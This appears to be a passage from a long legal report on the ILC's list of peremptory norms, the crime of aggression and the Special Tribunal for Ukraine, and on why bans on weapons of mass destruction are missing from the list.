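| 2001, final articles on state responsibility | All eight | Nothing |
| 2006, study group's report | All except self-determination | Piracy, the right of self-defence |
| 2006, study group's conclusions | All except crimes against humanity, and apartheid without racial discrimination | Nothing |
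| 2022, annex | All eight | Nothing |

Torture, crimes against humanity and the basic rules of humanitarian law first appeared among the listed norms in 2001. The 1984 torture convention helps explain why torture was added. The removal of the bans on piracy and massive pollution, and of sovereign equality, is harder to explain, because the Commission never found that states had stopped regarding these norms as peremptory. The ban on piracy was among the suggestions of 1966, was missing in 2001, returned in one of the two texts of 2006 and was missing again in 2022. The Commission says that the annex does not exclude any of these three norms, so a lawyer may still argue that piracy violates a peremptory norm.

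The wording also changed from "use of force" to "aggression" and from "slave trade" to "slavery". These changes may have narrowed the first norm and surely widened the second, but the Commission did not present either change as a decision about the law.

### What critics would add or take off

Some norms that are not on the list have real support. Tladi names, among others, the right to life, the right to a fair trial, and the bans on terrorism, human trafficking and returning refugees to danger. The ban on enforced disappearance, in which officials seize someone and conceal what happened to them, is perhaps the strongest candidate. The treaty against the practice allows no exceptions, even in war. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has repeatedly called the ban peremptory, and courts in Argentina and Peru have described it in similar terms. But much of this evidence comes from the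 Americas, and the ILC's test requires acceptance across regions.

Other omissions are more conspicuous. The list bans racial discrimination but not sex discrimination, an imbalance that Hilary Charlesworth and Christine Chinkin criticised in 1993, before the Commission settled on its present list. It doesn't mention any specific weapons, including nuclear weapons. It also has no environmental norm, although the Inter-American Court recognised one in 2025.

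The Commission can answer that its list is only a set of examples. This is a good legal answer, but courts and governments will probably cite the eight listed norms more readily than norms whose peremptory status they have to argue for themselves. Still, some restraint in adding norms is sensible. The law professor Dinah Shelton, whom Tladi quotes, found that writers had proposed a duty to assassinate dictators and a right to life for animals as peremptory norms.

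Others complain that the list is too long, nearly always because it includes self-determination. In 1969, Scheuner accepted that the bans on aggression and genocide were peremptory, but he thought self-determination offered no precise criteria and that admitting such "dynamic and political" principles would change the nature of jus cogens. Some governments already took the opposite view. Afghanistan gave self-determination as its example of a peremptory norm in 1967 comments that AALCO reproduces.

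### The dispute in the General Assembly

The ILC sends its finished work to the UN General Assembly, which usually takes note of it and attaches the text to a resolution. In 2022 the Commission also asked the Assembly to commend its conclusions on jus cogens to states and to others who might have to apply them. *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms* (Tladi 2024) is the fullest account of what followed. It is not a neutral one, since Tladi led the project, and it relies on what people told him about closed negotiations.

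Most governments welcomed the conclusions in the Assembly's legal committee, and only Armenia rejected the basic method of identifying peremptory norms. Critics mainly objected to the statement that such norms protect fundamental values and rank above other rules, the commentary's claim that the norms limit the Security Council, and the annex. In the later closed-door talks, the annex became the main obstacle. Michael Wood, a British member of the ILC, had warned in 2019 that a list would make the rest of the conclusions less acceptable to states.

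Israel, Morocco, China and Cameroon were the most vocal opponents at the first closed meeting, and they doubted that self-determination was peremptory. Slovakia's Matúš Košuth, who coordinated the negotiations, offered a draft that followed the Commission's request. The United States and Morocco did not want the resolution to reproduce the conclusions at all, and wanted it to mention the "divergent views" of states. Australia then proposed a compromise in which the conclusions would be attached to the resolution, but the resolution's own text would not mention the list.

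The United States and Britain could accept this, and the text went out under a silence procedure, which means that it passes unless a delegation objects before a deadline. Six did:

- China, Morocco and Cameroon objected because of the annex.
- Russia objected for other reasons.
- South Africa and Sierra Leone supported a resolution. They broke silence only after the opponents had done so, to preserve their original position, which was stronger than the compromise.

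The Assembly therefore postponed the matter for a year. Tladi points out that all four opponents faced accusations of breaching norms on the list. Separatists in Cameroon claim self-determination for its English-speaking regions, Morocco holds most of Western Sahara, China faces allegations of crimes against humanity and of denying self-determination, and Russia had invaded Ukraine. Tladi accepts that these states' views still count as evidence of what states accept, but argues that four states, or even ten, are far too few to strip an established norm of its peremptory status.

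This is persuasive if self-determination was already established as peremptory. The annex cannot show that it was, because the Commission did not test whether it was. Tladi's 2019 report has more evidence, but much of it shows only that the right is important or that states owe it to everyone (erga omnes), and neither makes a right peremptory. For example, both 1966 UN human rights covenants open with self-determination, and the ICJ in 1995 found its erga omnes character "irreproachable". The more direct evidence includes a 2004 German Constitutional Court order that called the right jus cogens, and a 1978 General Assembly resolution that made the validity of any agreement on Palestine depend on the Palestinians' inalienable rights. Israel was the only state to question the norm's status in the committee's 2018 debate. The case for including self-determination was probably good, but weaker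 than the case for including the prohibitions of genocide and slavery.

The legal committee finally agreed on a text on 17 November 2023, without a vote, and the full Assembly adopted it in December. The text, in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Sixth Committee* (2023), welcomes the end of the Commission's work and "takes note" of the conclusions, the annex, the commentaries and the range of governments' comments. It does not commend the conclusions, or reproduce them or the list. Compared with the Australian text, supporters gained a mention of the annex but lost the attachment of the conclusions. China, Morocco and Cameroon explained their positions afterwards, as did Lebanon on behalf of a group of 17 delegations.

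"Takes note" is neutral language in UN practice, so the resolution neither endorses nor rejects the eight norms. Commending the conclusions would have had much the same legal effect, because the ILC's work does not bind states. Tladi worries more that the ILC will learn to avoid sensitive subjects.

### Self-determination since 2024

The ICJ had relied on the right to self-determination for decades but had avoided calling it peremptory, even in its 2019 opinion on Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius. In July 2024, in an advisory opinion on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, the court held that self-determination is a peremptory norm "in cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". Tladi, who had joined the court that year, was one of the judges.

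The opinion is not binding, and the court said little about whether states as a whole accept that they can never set the right aside. Still, it is the most authoritative statement available, and it makes it hard to argue that self-determination does not belong on the list. But the court did not say whether the right is peremptory without a foreign occupier, so separatists in Cameroon, for instance, gain little from the opinion.

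### Disputes about scope

A government can accept that a norm is peremptory and still deny that it covers particular conduct. The Cameroonian case is arguably an example. Tladi expressly left open whether self-determination applies only to decolonisation and whether it ever gives a group within a state the right to secede. Some objections to listing self-determination may really be objections to a wide reading of it. An entry limited to colonial rule and foreign occupation might have met less resistance, though Morocco would probably have objected just as strongly.

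It is disputed whether the peremptory norm against the use of force covers all unlawful force or only aggression. The difference can determine whether a treaty is void, although Tladi treated it as a matter of terminology. Suppose two allies agree that their coastguards may fire on a third state's patrol boats whenever these cross a disputed line. Such shooting would be unlawful force, but a few shots may fall short of aggression, which the General Assembly in 1974 called "the most serious and dangerous form of the illegal use of force". The agreement is void if the norm covers all unlawful force. If the norm covers only aggression, the agreement may remain a valid treaty, although the UN Charter would take priority over it.

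The wider reading also has a problem, because a peremptory norm is supposed to allow no exemptions, yet states may lawfully use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The German lawyer Christian Tams answers that only the ban on unlawful force is peremptory, which makes the exceptions part of the rule. But then every disagreement about the limits of self-defence is also a disagreement about what the peremptory norm prohibits.

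Humanitarian law is the vaguest entry, since the annex does not say which rules are "basic". In 1996 the ICJ called many rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible" but declined to decide whether they were jus cogens. A trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought that most rules of humanitarian law were peremptory, especially those against war crimes. The ILC's study group in 2006 mentioned only the prohibition on attacking civilians. The difference between these answers is large, because the Geneva Conventions regulate even minor matters such as the monthly pay of prisoners of war.

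Even the ban on slavery, whose place on the list nobody seriously contests, is unclear in scope. Tladi reasoned that because treaties keep banning slavery "in all its forms", the norm must cover modern forms of slavery, "however they may be defined". That leaves a court to decide whether a particular case of debt bondage or forced marriage violates a peremptory norm.

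## What counts as the crime of aggression, and who can be tried for it?

The Nuremberg judges called starting a war of aggression "the supreme international crime", as Kreß recalls. But no international court has tried anyone for it since the trials of German and Japanese leaders after the Second World War. In *A Significant Precedent*, Schophaus (2026) singles it out among the core international crimes for how little courts have applied it. One reason is that states didn't agree on a definition for a permanent court until 2010. The bigger reason is probably that only leaders can commit this crime. The governments negotiating who could be tried for it were deciding when a court could try leaders like their own, and they left large gaps.

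### The 1974 definition

The states that wrote the UN Charter in 1945 rejected proposals to define aggression in it. The International Law Commission tried to define it in 1951 and failed, and its rapporteur concluded that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". The General Assembly then set up four successive special committees to work on the question. In *Definition of Aggression*, a short history for the UN, the British lawyer Elizabeth Wilmshurst attributes the delay partly to the Cold War and partly to a worry that any list of aggressive acts would be incomplete and so misleading. Crises such as Suez and Vietnam convinced some governments that they needed a definition more than ever, and others that it would limit the UN's freedom to act.

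The Assembly finally adopted a text by consensus on 14 December 1974. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* begins with a general formula: a state commits aggression if it uses armed force against another's "sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence", or in some other way that conflicts with the Charter. It then gives seven examples:

- invading or attacking another state's territory, or occupying or annexing it by force
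- bombarding it
- blockading its ports
- attacking its armed forces
- using troops stationed there in breach of the host's conditions, or keeping them there after its consent ends
- letting another state use one's own territory to attack a third
- sending armed bands to carry out attacks of similar gravity, or being substantially involved in this

The Security Council may find that acts not on the list are also aggression, or that a listed act was not, for example because it was not serious enough. The example about armed bands was one of the hardest to agree on. Earlier drafts covered organising and supporting such groups, and the negotiators reached consensus by narrowing this to "sending" them. A government that only arms rebels across the border therefore probably falls outside the definition.

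The Assembly meant the text as a guide for the Security Council, which according to Wilmshurst has rarely if ever used it. It was also a poor basis for criminal trials. Article 5 makes a "war of aggression" a crime, whereas mere "aggression" gives rise to "international responsibility", which is a matter for states. The definition does not explain how to tell the two apart.

### What Kampala added

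The Rome Statute of 1998 listed aggression among the crimes of the International Criminal Court (ICC) but left its definition and the rules on jurisdiction for later. The court's member states agreed both in June 2010 at a conference in Kampala, Uganda. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025) reproduces these Kampala amendments. Under the new Article 8 bis, a prosecutor has to prove three things:

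- A state committed an act of aggression. The article reuses the general formula and the seven examples of 1974.
- The act was a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter by its "character, gravity and scale".
- The accused planned, prepared, initiated or executed the act, and was in a position "effectively to exercise control over or to direct" the state's political or military action.

The requirement of control also applies to accomplices, so the ICC could not convict a soldier who fought in the war or a manufacturer who supplied it. A person can meet the requirement without holding formal office, but it is still stricter than the test American tribunals used at Nuremberg in the late 1940s, which was whether someone could shape or influence policy.

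National courts have also struggled with this limit. Zubova (2026), in *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression*, describes how Ukrainian courts convicted several Russians and Ukrainians of aggression, then refined the crime's definition and scope to comply with international law.

### Three test cases

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a very clear case of aggression. Invasion is the first example on the list, the operation was very large, and Russia's claim of self-defence had little support. The Russian president meets the leadership test, and the defence minister and the most senior generals most likely do too. A colonel who led a tank regiment across the border does not, though a court could try him for any war crimes he committed.

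Suppose thirty soldiers cross a border, blow up a radar station, kill two guards and return the same night. The raid is on the list because it is an attack on another state's territory and forces, but it almost certainly lacks the gravity and scale needed for the sending state's leaders to have committed the crime. The state has still used force unlawfully and owes reparation. Article 8 bis sets no threshold in deaths, days or square kilometres, so it is unclear how a court should treat weekly raids over a year, or a single missile that kills a head of government.

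The third case is a state that bombs its neighbour for six weeks, without the Security Council's authority, to stop the massacre of a minority. The gravity and scale of the act are not in doubt, so the argument would be about its character. The prosecution would point out that the Charter allows only two exceptions to its ban on force, self-defence and Council authorisation, and that the 1974 definition accepts no justification for aggression "of whatever nature". The defence would answer that a violation is not "manifest" if lawyers seriously disagree about whether it is a violation. At Kampala the United States, attending as an observer, proposed an understanding that force used to prevent atrocity crimes would not count as aggression, but the conference did not adopt it.

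A leader who really stopped a massacre with limited force would probably not be convicted, because judges could find that the violation was not "manifest". But the definition does not exempt such leaders, and they could not be sure beforehand that they would avoid conviction. A humanitarian claim cannot be enough by itself to clear a leader, since Vladimir Putin also said in 2022 that he was protecting people from genocide.

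### Whom the ICC can reach

An ICC case can begin with a referral by the Security Council, a referral by a member state or an investigation by the prosecutor. Without the Council, the court can try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes if they happened on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction, or if the accused is a national of one. This is why it could issue a warrant for Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, although Russia is not a member. The rules for aggression are much tighter:

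1. If the Security Council refers a situation, the court can try leaders of any state, member or not. Each of the five permanent members can veto a referral.
2. Without a referral, the court cannot act if the accused is a national of a non-member or the crime took place on a non-member's territory. It therefore cannot try Russian leaders for invading Ukraine, but it also could not try a member's leaders for invading Russia.
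3. A member can opt out by sending the court a declaration before it commits the act. This shields its own leaders but does not protect anyone who attacks it.
4. If a member has not ratified the Kampala amendments, the court probably cannot act when that member is either the attacker or the victim, though this is disputed.

The dispute arises because two provisions are hard to reconcile. The Kampala text lets the court act over aggression by a "State Party" unless that state has opted out. On one reading, this covers a member that does nothing, at least if it attacks a state that has ratified the amendment. Governments that disagree rely on the Rome Statute's general rule for amendments that add or change crimes, which protects any member that has not accepted the amendment. In 2017 the Assembly of States Parties, made up of the court's member states, endorsed the second reading by consensus.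 Whether a resolution can bind the judges is contested, and no case has required them to decide.

| Attacker | Victim | Can the ICC act without the Security Council? |
|---|---|---|
| Member that has ratified | Member that has ratified | Yes |
| Member that has opted out | Any state | No |
| Member that has not ratified | Member that has ratified | No, under the 2017 decision |
| Member that has ratified | Member that has not ratified | No, under the 2017 decision |
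| Non-member | Any state | No |
| Any state | Non-member | No |

Even if the answer is yes, the prosecutor must first check whether the Council has found an act of aggression. If it has not done so within six months, the prosecutor needs permission from the court's pre-trial judges to proceed, and the Council can still suspend the investigation.

The court's jurisdiction over aggression required 30 ratifications and a further vote by the members, and it began on 17 July 2018. By July 2025, 49 of the 125 members had ratified, and the court had opened no investigations into aggression. Even if no state opts out, those 49 ratifications cover only about 6 percent of the possible pairings of attacker and victim among the world's roughly 195 states. Most of the covered pairings are between states that are unlikely to fight each other.

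### The review of July 2025

The Kampala conference had also agreed to review the amendments seven years after the court's jurisdiction began. For that review, held in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025, Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed to bring the court's jurisdiction over aggression into line with its jurisdiction over the other crimes. The court could then try a case if either the state attacked or the accused's own state had accepted the aggression rules. The proposal would remove the opt-out and the exclusion of non-members, so the court could try a Russian or American president for attacking a state that had accepted the rules. Thirty-seven states, including the five sponsors, backed the proposal.

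Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and Britain led the opposition, and Australia joined them. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap*, they argued that members had not reached consensus, the session was too short for such a decision, and some states would have to change their domestic law. Other governments defended the opt-out as part of a hard-won compromise.

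It was also legally unclear which rule governed the amendment's entry into force. Amendments to the definition of a crime bind only the members that accept them. Most other amendments bind every member, but only once seven-eighths of them (109 states at the time) have ratified. The sponsors stressed that they were changing jurisdiction and not the definition, which seems to call for the seven-eighths rule. But reaching that threshold was hopeless, given fewer than 50 ratifications in fifteen years. A draft resolution from Liechtenstein would have applied the amendment only to states that accepted it. Some delegations thought the Assembly could devise its own procedure, as the Kampala conference arguably had. Others replied that it could do so only by consensus, and there was no consensus.

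The five leading opponents first proposed waiting until two-thirds of the members had ratified the Kampala amendments. At the average pace since 2010, that would have taken until about 2036. Their final proposal limited the wait to seven years. The United States, again an observer, had imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and four of its judges earlier that year. At the session, it threatened further measures unless the court dropped its cases against Americans and Israelis.

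The members compromised on timing. In *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025), the Assembly committed itself to "strengthening the jurisdiction of the Court" over aggression, but postponed the proposal until another special session in 2029, with a two-day meeting in 2027 to take stock. The campaign group GIPA, in *Outcome of the Special Session*, blames the five opponents and claims that most members present supported the amendment. That may be true, but without consensus an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members.

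### A separate tribunal for Ukraine

Ukraine joined the ICC on 1 January 2025, but this did not let the court try Russians for aggression, because Russia had not joined. On 25 June 2025 Ukraine signed an agreement to create the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that expelled Russia in 2022. *Tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) notes that it is the first international tribunal for this crime since Nuremberg and Tokyo.

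The tribunal's legal basis is Ukraine's power to try crimes committed on its territory, including those by foreigners. Ukraine's criminal code already covers aggression, and the agreement lets an international court exercise Ukraine's jurisdiction over those who bear "the greatest responsibility". The tribunal therefore needs neither Russia's consent nor a Security Council resolution. Its prosecutor can investigate only cases that Ukraine's prosecutor general refers, and may decline a referral. The statute does not limit the accused to Russians, so Belarusian leaders who let Russia attack from their territory could also face charges.

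The statute adopts the general terms of the Kampala definition, including the requirement of a manifest violation and the restriction to leaders, but omits the list of examples. It also requires the judges to take account of UN General Assembly resolutions on Ukraine, several of which already condemn Russia's aggression. This is a little awkward for a court that must presume innocence, but it is less unfair than it looks because the resolutions do not establish what any particular person planned or ordered.

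The tribunal also cannot convict anyone without first finding that Russia committed aggression, and Russia has not accepted its jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice refuses to decide cases that would require it to rule on the legal responsibility of a state that is not a party to the case. Schophaus leaves open how far this principle affects a criminal court whose powers come from one state.

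### Serving leaders

International law gives officials two kinds of immunity from foreign courts. Functional immunity covers official acts and continues after the official leaves office. Personal immunity covers everything a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister does, but ends when they leave office. Functional immunity does not apply before the Special Tribunal, but personal immunity in effect does.

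The prosecutor may investigate Putin while he is president, prepare an indictment and publish the charges, but may not use any measure of constraint against him. The pre-trial judge cannot confirm the indictment and must suspend the case until he leaves office or Russia waives his immunity. The tribunal may try people in their absence only after a judge has confirmed the charges, so it cannot try Putin this way while his case is suspended. It could try a defence minister or a general in their absence, and they would have the right to a retrial if they later appeared. An amnesty would not protect any of them.

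The public might still be able to infer from a suspension that the judge had found reasonable grounds for the charge. A judge who finds too little evidence has to dismiss the indictment, even if it concerns a president, so suspending the case would seem to mean that the evidence was sufficient.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had instead asked in June 2024 for a tribunal without personal immunity, as Uribe Bustamante (2026) notes in *Rethinking Personal Immunities before International Courts*. The usual argument is about whether the tribunal is international enough to disregard that immunity. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that national courts may not try another state's serving foreign minister, but added in passing that certain international courts may. If the tribunal has only the powers Ukraine gives it, it is hard to see how it could try someone a Ukrainian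 court cannot. The case for ignoring immunity is stronger if the tribunal acts for a wider community of states. Uribe Bustamante would rather focus on the gravity of aggression and the interests the prohibition protects.

The cautious rule makes the tribunal's judgments easier to defend and probably made it easier for governments to join. But it has a serious drawback, because the crime applies only to people who control a state, and the rule protects three of the officials most likely to have that control.

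### Where the tribunal stands

The tribunal has been legally established but does not yet have a prosecutor or judges. A management committee of participating states will elect them and approve the budget, under a further agreement that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine* lists Australia, Costa Rica, the European Union and 34 Council of Europe members as intending to take part. The Netherlands has offered to host the tribunal for as long as it exists.

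Before practical work can start, the agreement needs at least 16 ratifications, and the tribunal needs enough money in hand for its establishment and first year, plus pledges for the following two years. Ukraine's parliament approved the agreement on 25 November 2026 by 293 votes, making Ukraine the tenth state to finish its domestic procedures, according to the news site h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026). The other nine are Britain, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law on 28 November, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (2026).

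### Is one war too few?

When the Council of Europe's secretary general, Alain Berset, signed the agreement, he said that international law must apply to everyone, without double standards. Critics can reply that a court for a single war is itself a double standard, and the behaviour of some of its backers supports them. Britain, France and Australia intend to join the tribunal but opposed the ICC amendment that could have exposed their own leaders to the same charge. Britain and Australia also joined the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had no clear authority from the Security Council, and no court has tried anyone for the decision to invade.

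Supporters answer that the tribunal fills a gap, as the International Bar Association's *Protecting the UN Charter through Accountability* (2026) puts it. No existing court can try Russia's leaders for the invasion, and abandoning this tribunal would not bring anyone to trial for Iraq. The tribunal's definition of aggression is general, so another court could apply it to another war. Kreß describes a similar hope at Nuremberg, where Jackson could not extend the charge to Stalin but wanted to state the principle clearly enough for others to apply it fully later.

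The charge of hypocrisy also fits only some of the backers. By May 2026, 36 states had said they intended to join, and 27 of them belonged to the group that supported the ICC amendment, and so wanted a rule that could apply to their own leaders.

The lack of support outside Europe is a more lasting problem. The news outlet Центр журналистских расследований (2026) reports in *Представитель Совета Европы призвал страны ООН присоединяться к Спецтрибуналу по агрессии РФ* that Gianluca Esposito, a senior Council of Europe official, said in October 2026 that the tribunal's legitimacy would depend on broad and diverse participation. *What Made the Extraordinary African Chambers Work?* (Arinze-Onyia, 2026) compares the tribunal with the court that Senegal and the African Union created to try Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. That court also existed for one set of crimes, and it convicted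 him in 2016. But Chad belonged to the African Union and cooperated with the investigation for much of it, whereas Russia is outside the Council of Europe and rejects the tribunal entirely.

Governments that want the trial over the invasion of Ukraine but not a general rule can fairly be criticised for selectivity, although selectivity is not a defence for anyone who planned the invasion. Those governments will have to take a position on the general rule again in 2029.

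## Why are weapons of mass destruction not on the list?

None of the eight norms on the International Law Commission's (ILC) list forbids the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their warheads or build more. They held an estimated 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026). The list has no ban on biological or chemical weapons either, although almost every state has promised never to have them. These omissions probably have different causes. A nuclear ban is absent because too many governments want to keep the weapons available, while the biological and chemical bans may be absent largely because of how the ILC compiled its list.

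### What the treaties forbid

States have generally outlawed weapons of mass destruction one kind at a time, as the International Court of Justice (1996) observed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but many states reserved the right to reply in kind, so for them it was little more than a promise not to use such weapons first. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned the weapons themselves.

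The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear device before 1967, to keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. It required every other party to forgo nuclear weapons, and all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) of 2017 is the only worldwide treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its parties.

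The table shows how many of the 197 states that could join each treaty are outside it. The figures are for the end of 2025, except those for the TPNW, which are for November 2026.

| Treaty | What parties may not do | States outside | Notice to leave | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, 1972 | Develop, make, acquire or keep the weapons | 14 | Three months | No inspectors; a party can complain to the Security Council |
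| Chemical, 1993 | The same, and use them | 4 | 90 days | Declarations, and inspections by a permanent organisation |
| NPT, 1968 | Acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five | 5 | Three months | International inspectors track nuclear material in states without the weapons |
| TPNW, 2017 | Develop, test, make, keep, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons | 122 | Twelve months | The same inspectors; no body yet to verify disarmament |

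The lack of inspectors has weakened the biological treaty. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. A plan to add inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected it. The chemical treaty does have inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The NPT's main gap is its membership, because four of the five states outside it (India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan) have nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains that the TPNW's parties can later choose a body to verify disarmament. They have not needed one yet because no nuclear-armed state has joined.

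### How much does a right to leave prove?

All four treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea invoked the NPT's clause in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A ban does not seem absolute if a government can withdraw from it by giving three months' notice.

But a right to leave a treaty doesn't show that the rule behind it lacks peremptory rank. A state can leave the Genocide Convention at the end of any five-year term, and the torture convention on a year's notice, without giving a reason. The Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims also have exit clauses, though the International Court of Justice noted in 1996 that no state had used the exit clauses in humanitarian treaties. Nobody thinks that a state could leave the Genocide Convention and then lawfully commit genocide. Under Article 43 of the Vienna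 Convention, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty it has under other international law.

The weapons clauses are some evidence of what governments believed. They describe a situation in which a state might need the weapon, whereas no treaty suggests that a state might need genocide to survive. I put little weight on this, though, because negotiators copied the formula from a 1963 nuclear test ban treaty and it has become standard. Even the TPNW contains it, although Article 1 of that treaty, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), binds parties "never under any circumstances" to have nuclear weapons, and its supporters surely did not mean to leave room for a justified arsenal.

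### The 1996 opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The Assembly did not ask about possession. The ICJ answered in its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

The judges first looked for a specific ban and found none in the treaties, since states had never understood the old bans on poison to cover nuclear weapons. Opponents of the weapons argued that customary law banned them, pointing out that nobody had used one since 1945. Some states that defended the weapons replied that the circumstances that might justify using them had fortunately not arisen. Because states were divided, and many still relied on deterrence, the court could not find that they regarded non-use as a legal duty. It held by 11 votes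 to 3 that no "comprehensive and universal prohibition" existed.

The court then considered humanitarian law, which forbids attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, and unnecessary suffering for soldiers. The United States, Britain and Russia accepted that this law applies to nuclear weapons. Britain argued that some uses could comply with it, such as a small warhead fired at warships on the high seas. The court noted that no government had specified when such a strike would be justified, or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. It found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but could not say with certainty that every use would break it.

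The court's final answer was that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide whether this would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's survival at stake. The judges split 7 to 7 on this answer, and the President, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to adopt it.

The seven dissenters disagreed with one another about the law. According to the International Court of Justice's summaries of their opinions, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma thought any use of nuclear weapons was unlawful, while Stephen Schwebel and Gilbert Guillaume thought some uses could be lawful. Mohamed Shahabuddeen wanted a definite answer either way, Rosalyn Higgins thought the court had not shown its reasoning, and Shigeru Oda thought it should not have answered at all. The tied vote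 therefore does not mean that half the court considered nuclear weapons legal.

Several states had argued that the humanitarian rules were jus cogens. The court declined to rule on this because the General Assembly had asked only whether the rules applied to nuclear weapons and with what result. The answer to that does not depend on the rules' rank, since breaking an ordinary rule is also unlawful. But rank matters to the question the court left open. If the rule against attacking civilians is peremptory, a state cannot excuse a breach by pleading that it was fighting for survival. Bedjaoui wrote that extreme self-defence cannot release a state from "intransgressible" humanitarian norms, which is hard to reconcile with the reservation he voted for. To rule on jus cogens, the judges would have had to address this conflict, and they might well have failed to agree.

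### The Marshall Islands cases

The judges did agree unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, tried to enforce that duty. It filed claims against nine states on 24 April 2014, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. Only the claims against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

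Those three claims failed in October 2016 before the court considered whether anyone had broken the duty. The International Court of Justice can decide only an existing dispute, and its *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) explains that the respondent must have been aware, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant opposed its views. Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing in their legal obligations. But Britain was not there, and the statement did not mention anything Britain in particular had done. The court split 8 to 8 in the British case, which the President decided with a casting vote, and 9 to 7 in the other two.

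Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, accuses the court of having "bowed to nuclear weapons States". The awareness test is hard on a claimant whose opponents' policies are public and decades old. But the court's President, Ronny Abraham, explained that he was following recent precedents despite having earlier expressed reservations about them, so deference to nuclear powers isn't the only plausible explanation. In principle the Marshall Islands could have sent Britain a formal complaint and sued again. In February 2017, however, Britain stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over claims about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the NPT also consent and take part.

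### The treaty without the nuclear states

The TPNW had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 (allAfrica, 2026). The conference's final declaration rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026).

In October 2018, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) jointly objected to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They argued that it ignored the security conditions that make deterrence necessary and could undermine the NPT. They said they would never join it and denied that it contributed to customary law, from which peremptory norms usually arise.

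### Power, deterrence or the majority rule?

The interests of powerful states explain much of this omission. A peremptory ban on possessing nuclear weapons would void any agreement to host another country's warheads, and Norwegian People's Aid lists seven states, including Germany, Italy and Belarus, whose conduct in 2025 conflicted with the TPNW's ban on hosting. The history of biological and chemical weapons also fits this explanation. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1990 it agreed with the Soviet Union to destroy most of their chemical stocks. The treaties banning these weapons therefore came after the strongest military powers had lost interest in at least one use of them or in keeping large stocks.

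But powerful states also accepted a peremptory ban on aggression, which restricts them, at least in law. And most of the states that rely on nuclear weapons don't own any. Nine states have them, and 33 others rely on an ally's, including Iceland, which has no army.

Belief in deterrence better explains these allies' position. In 1996 the court reasoned that threatening to use force is unlawful if using it would be. Deterrence depends on a credible threat of use, so a ban on all use would make deterrence illegal. A government that relies on deterrence therefore cannot accept such a ban, however much it fears a nuclear war. Schwebel's example of what it might lose was Iraq, which may have held back its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 because it took an American warning as a nuclear threat.

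Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the 2026 conference, gave the main reply. He said the idea that states can keep nuclear weapons forever without using them, even by accident, "defies credibility". He may be right about the long run, but that does not change what governments that rely on deterrence accept as law today.

Their refusal is enough because the International Law Commission requires a majority that is representative as well as very large. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 71 percent of states as supporters of the treaty, including all 54 in Africa, but 33 of Europe's 47 states are opposed. The 71 percent also overstates legal acceptance, because it includes states that have only voted for the treaty in the General Assembly.

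Judges have disagreed about whether the opponents' power should also count. Schwebel stressed that the nuclear states and their supporters had most of the world's power and much of its population. Shi Jiuyong, the Chinese judge, answered that states are legally equal and that deterrence is a policy with no weight in making law. The ILC's test is closer to Shi's view, but a nuclear ban would probably still fail it because of European opposition.

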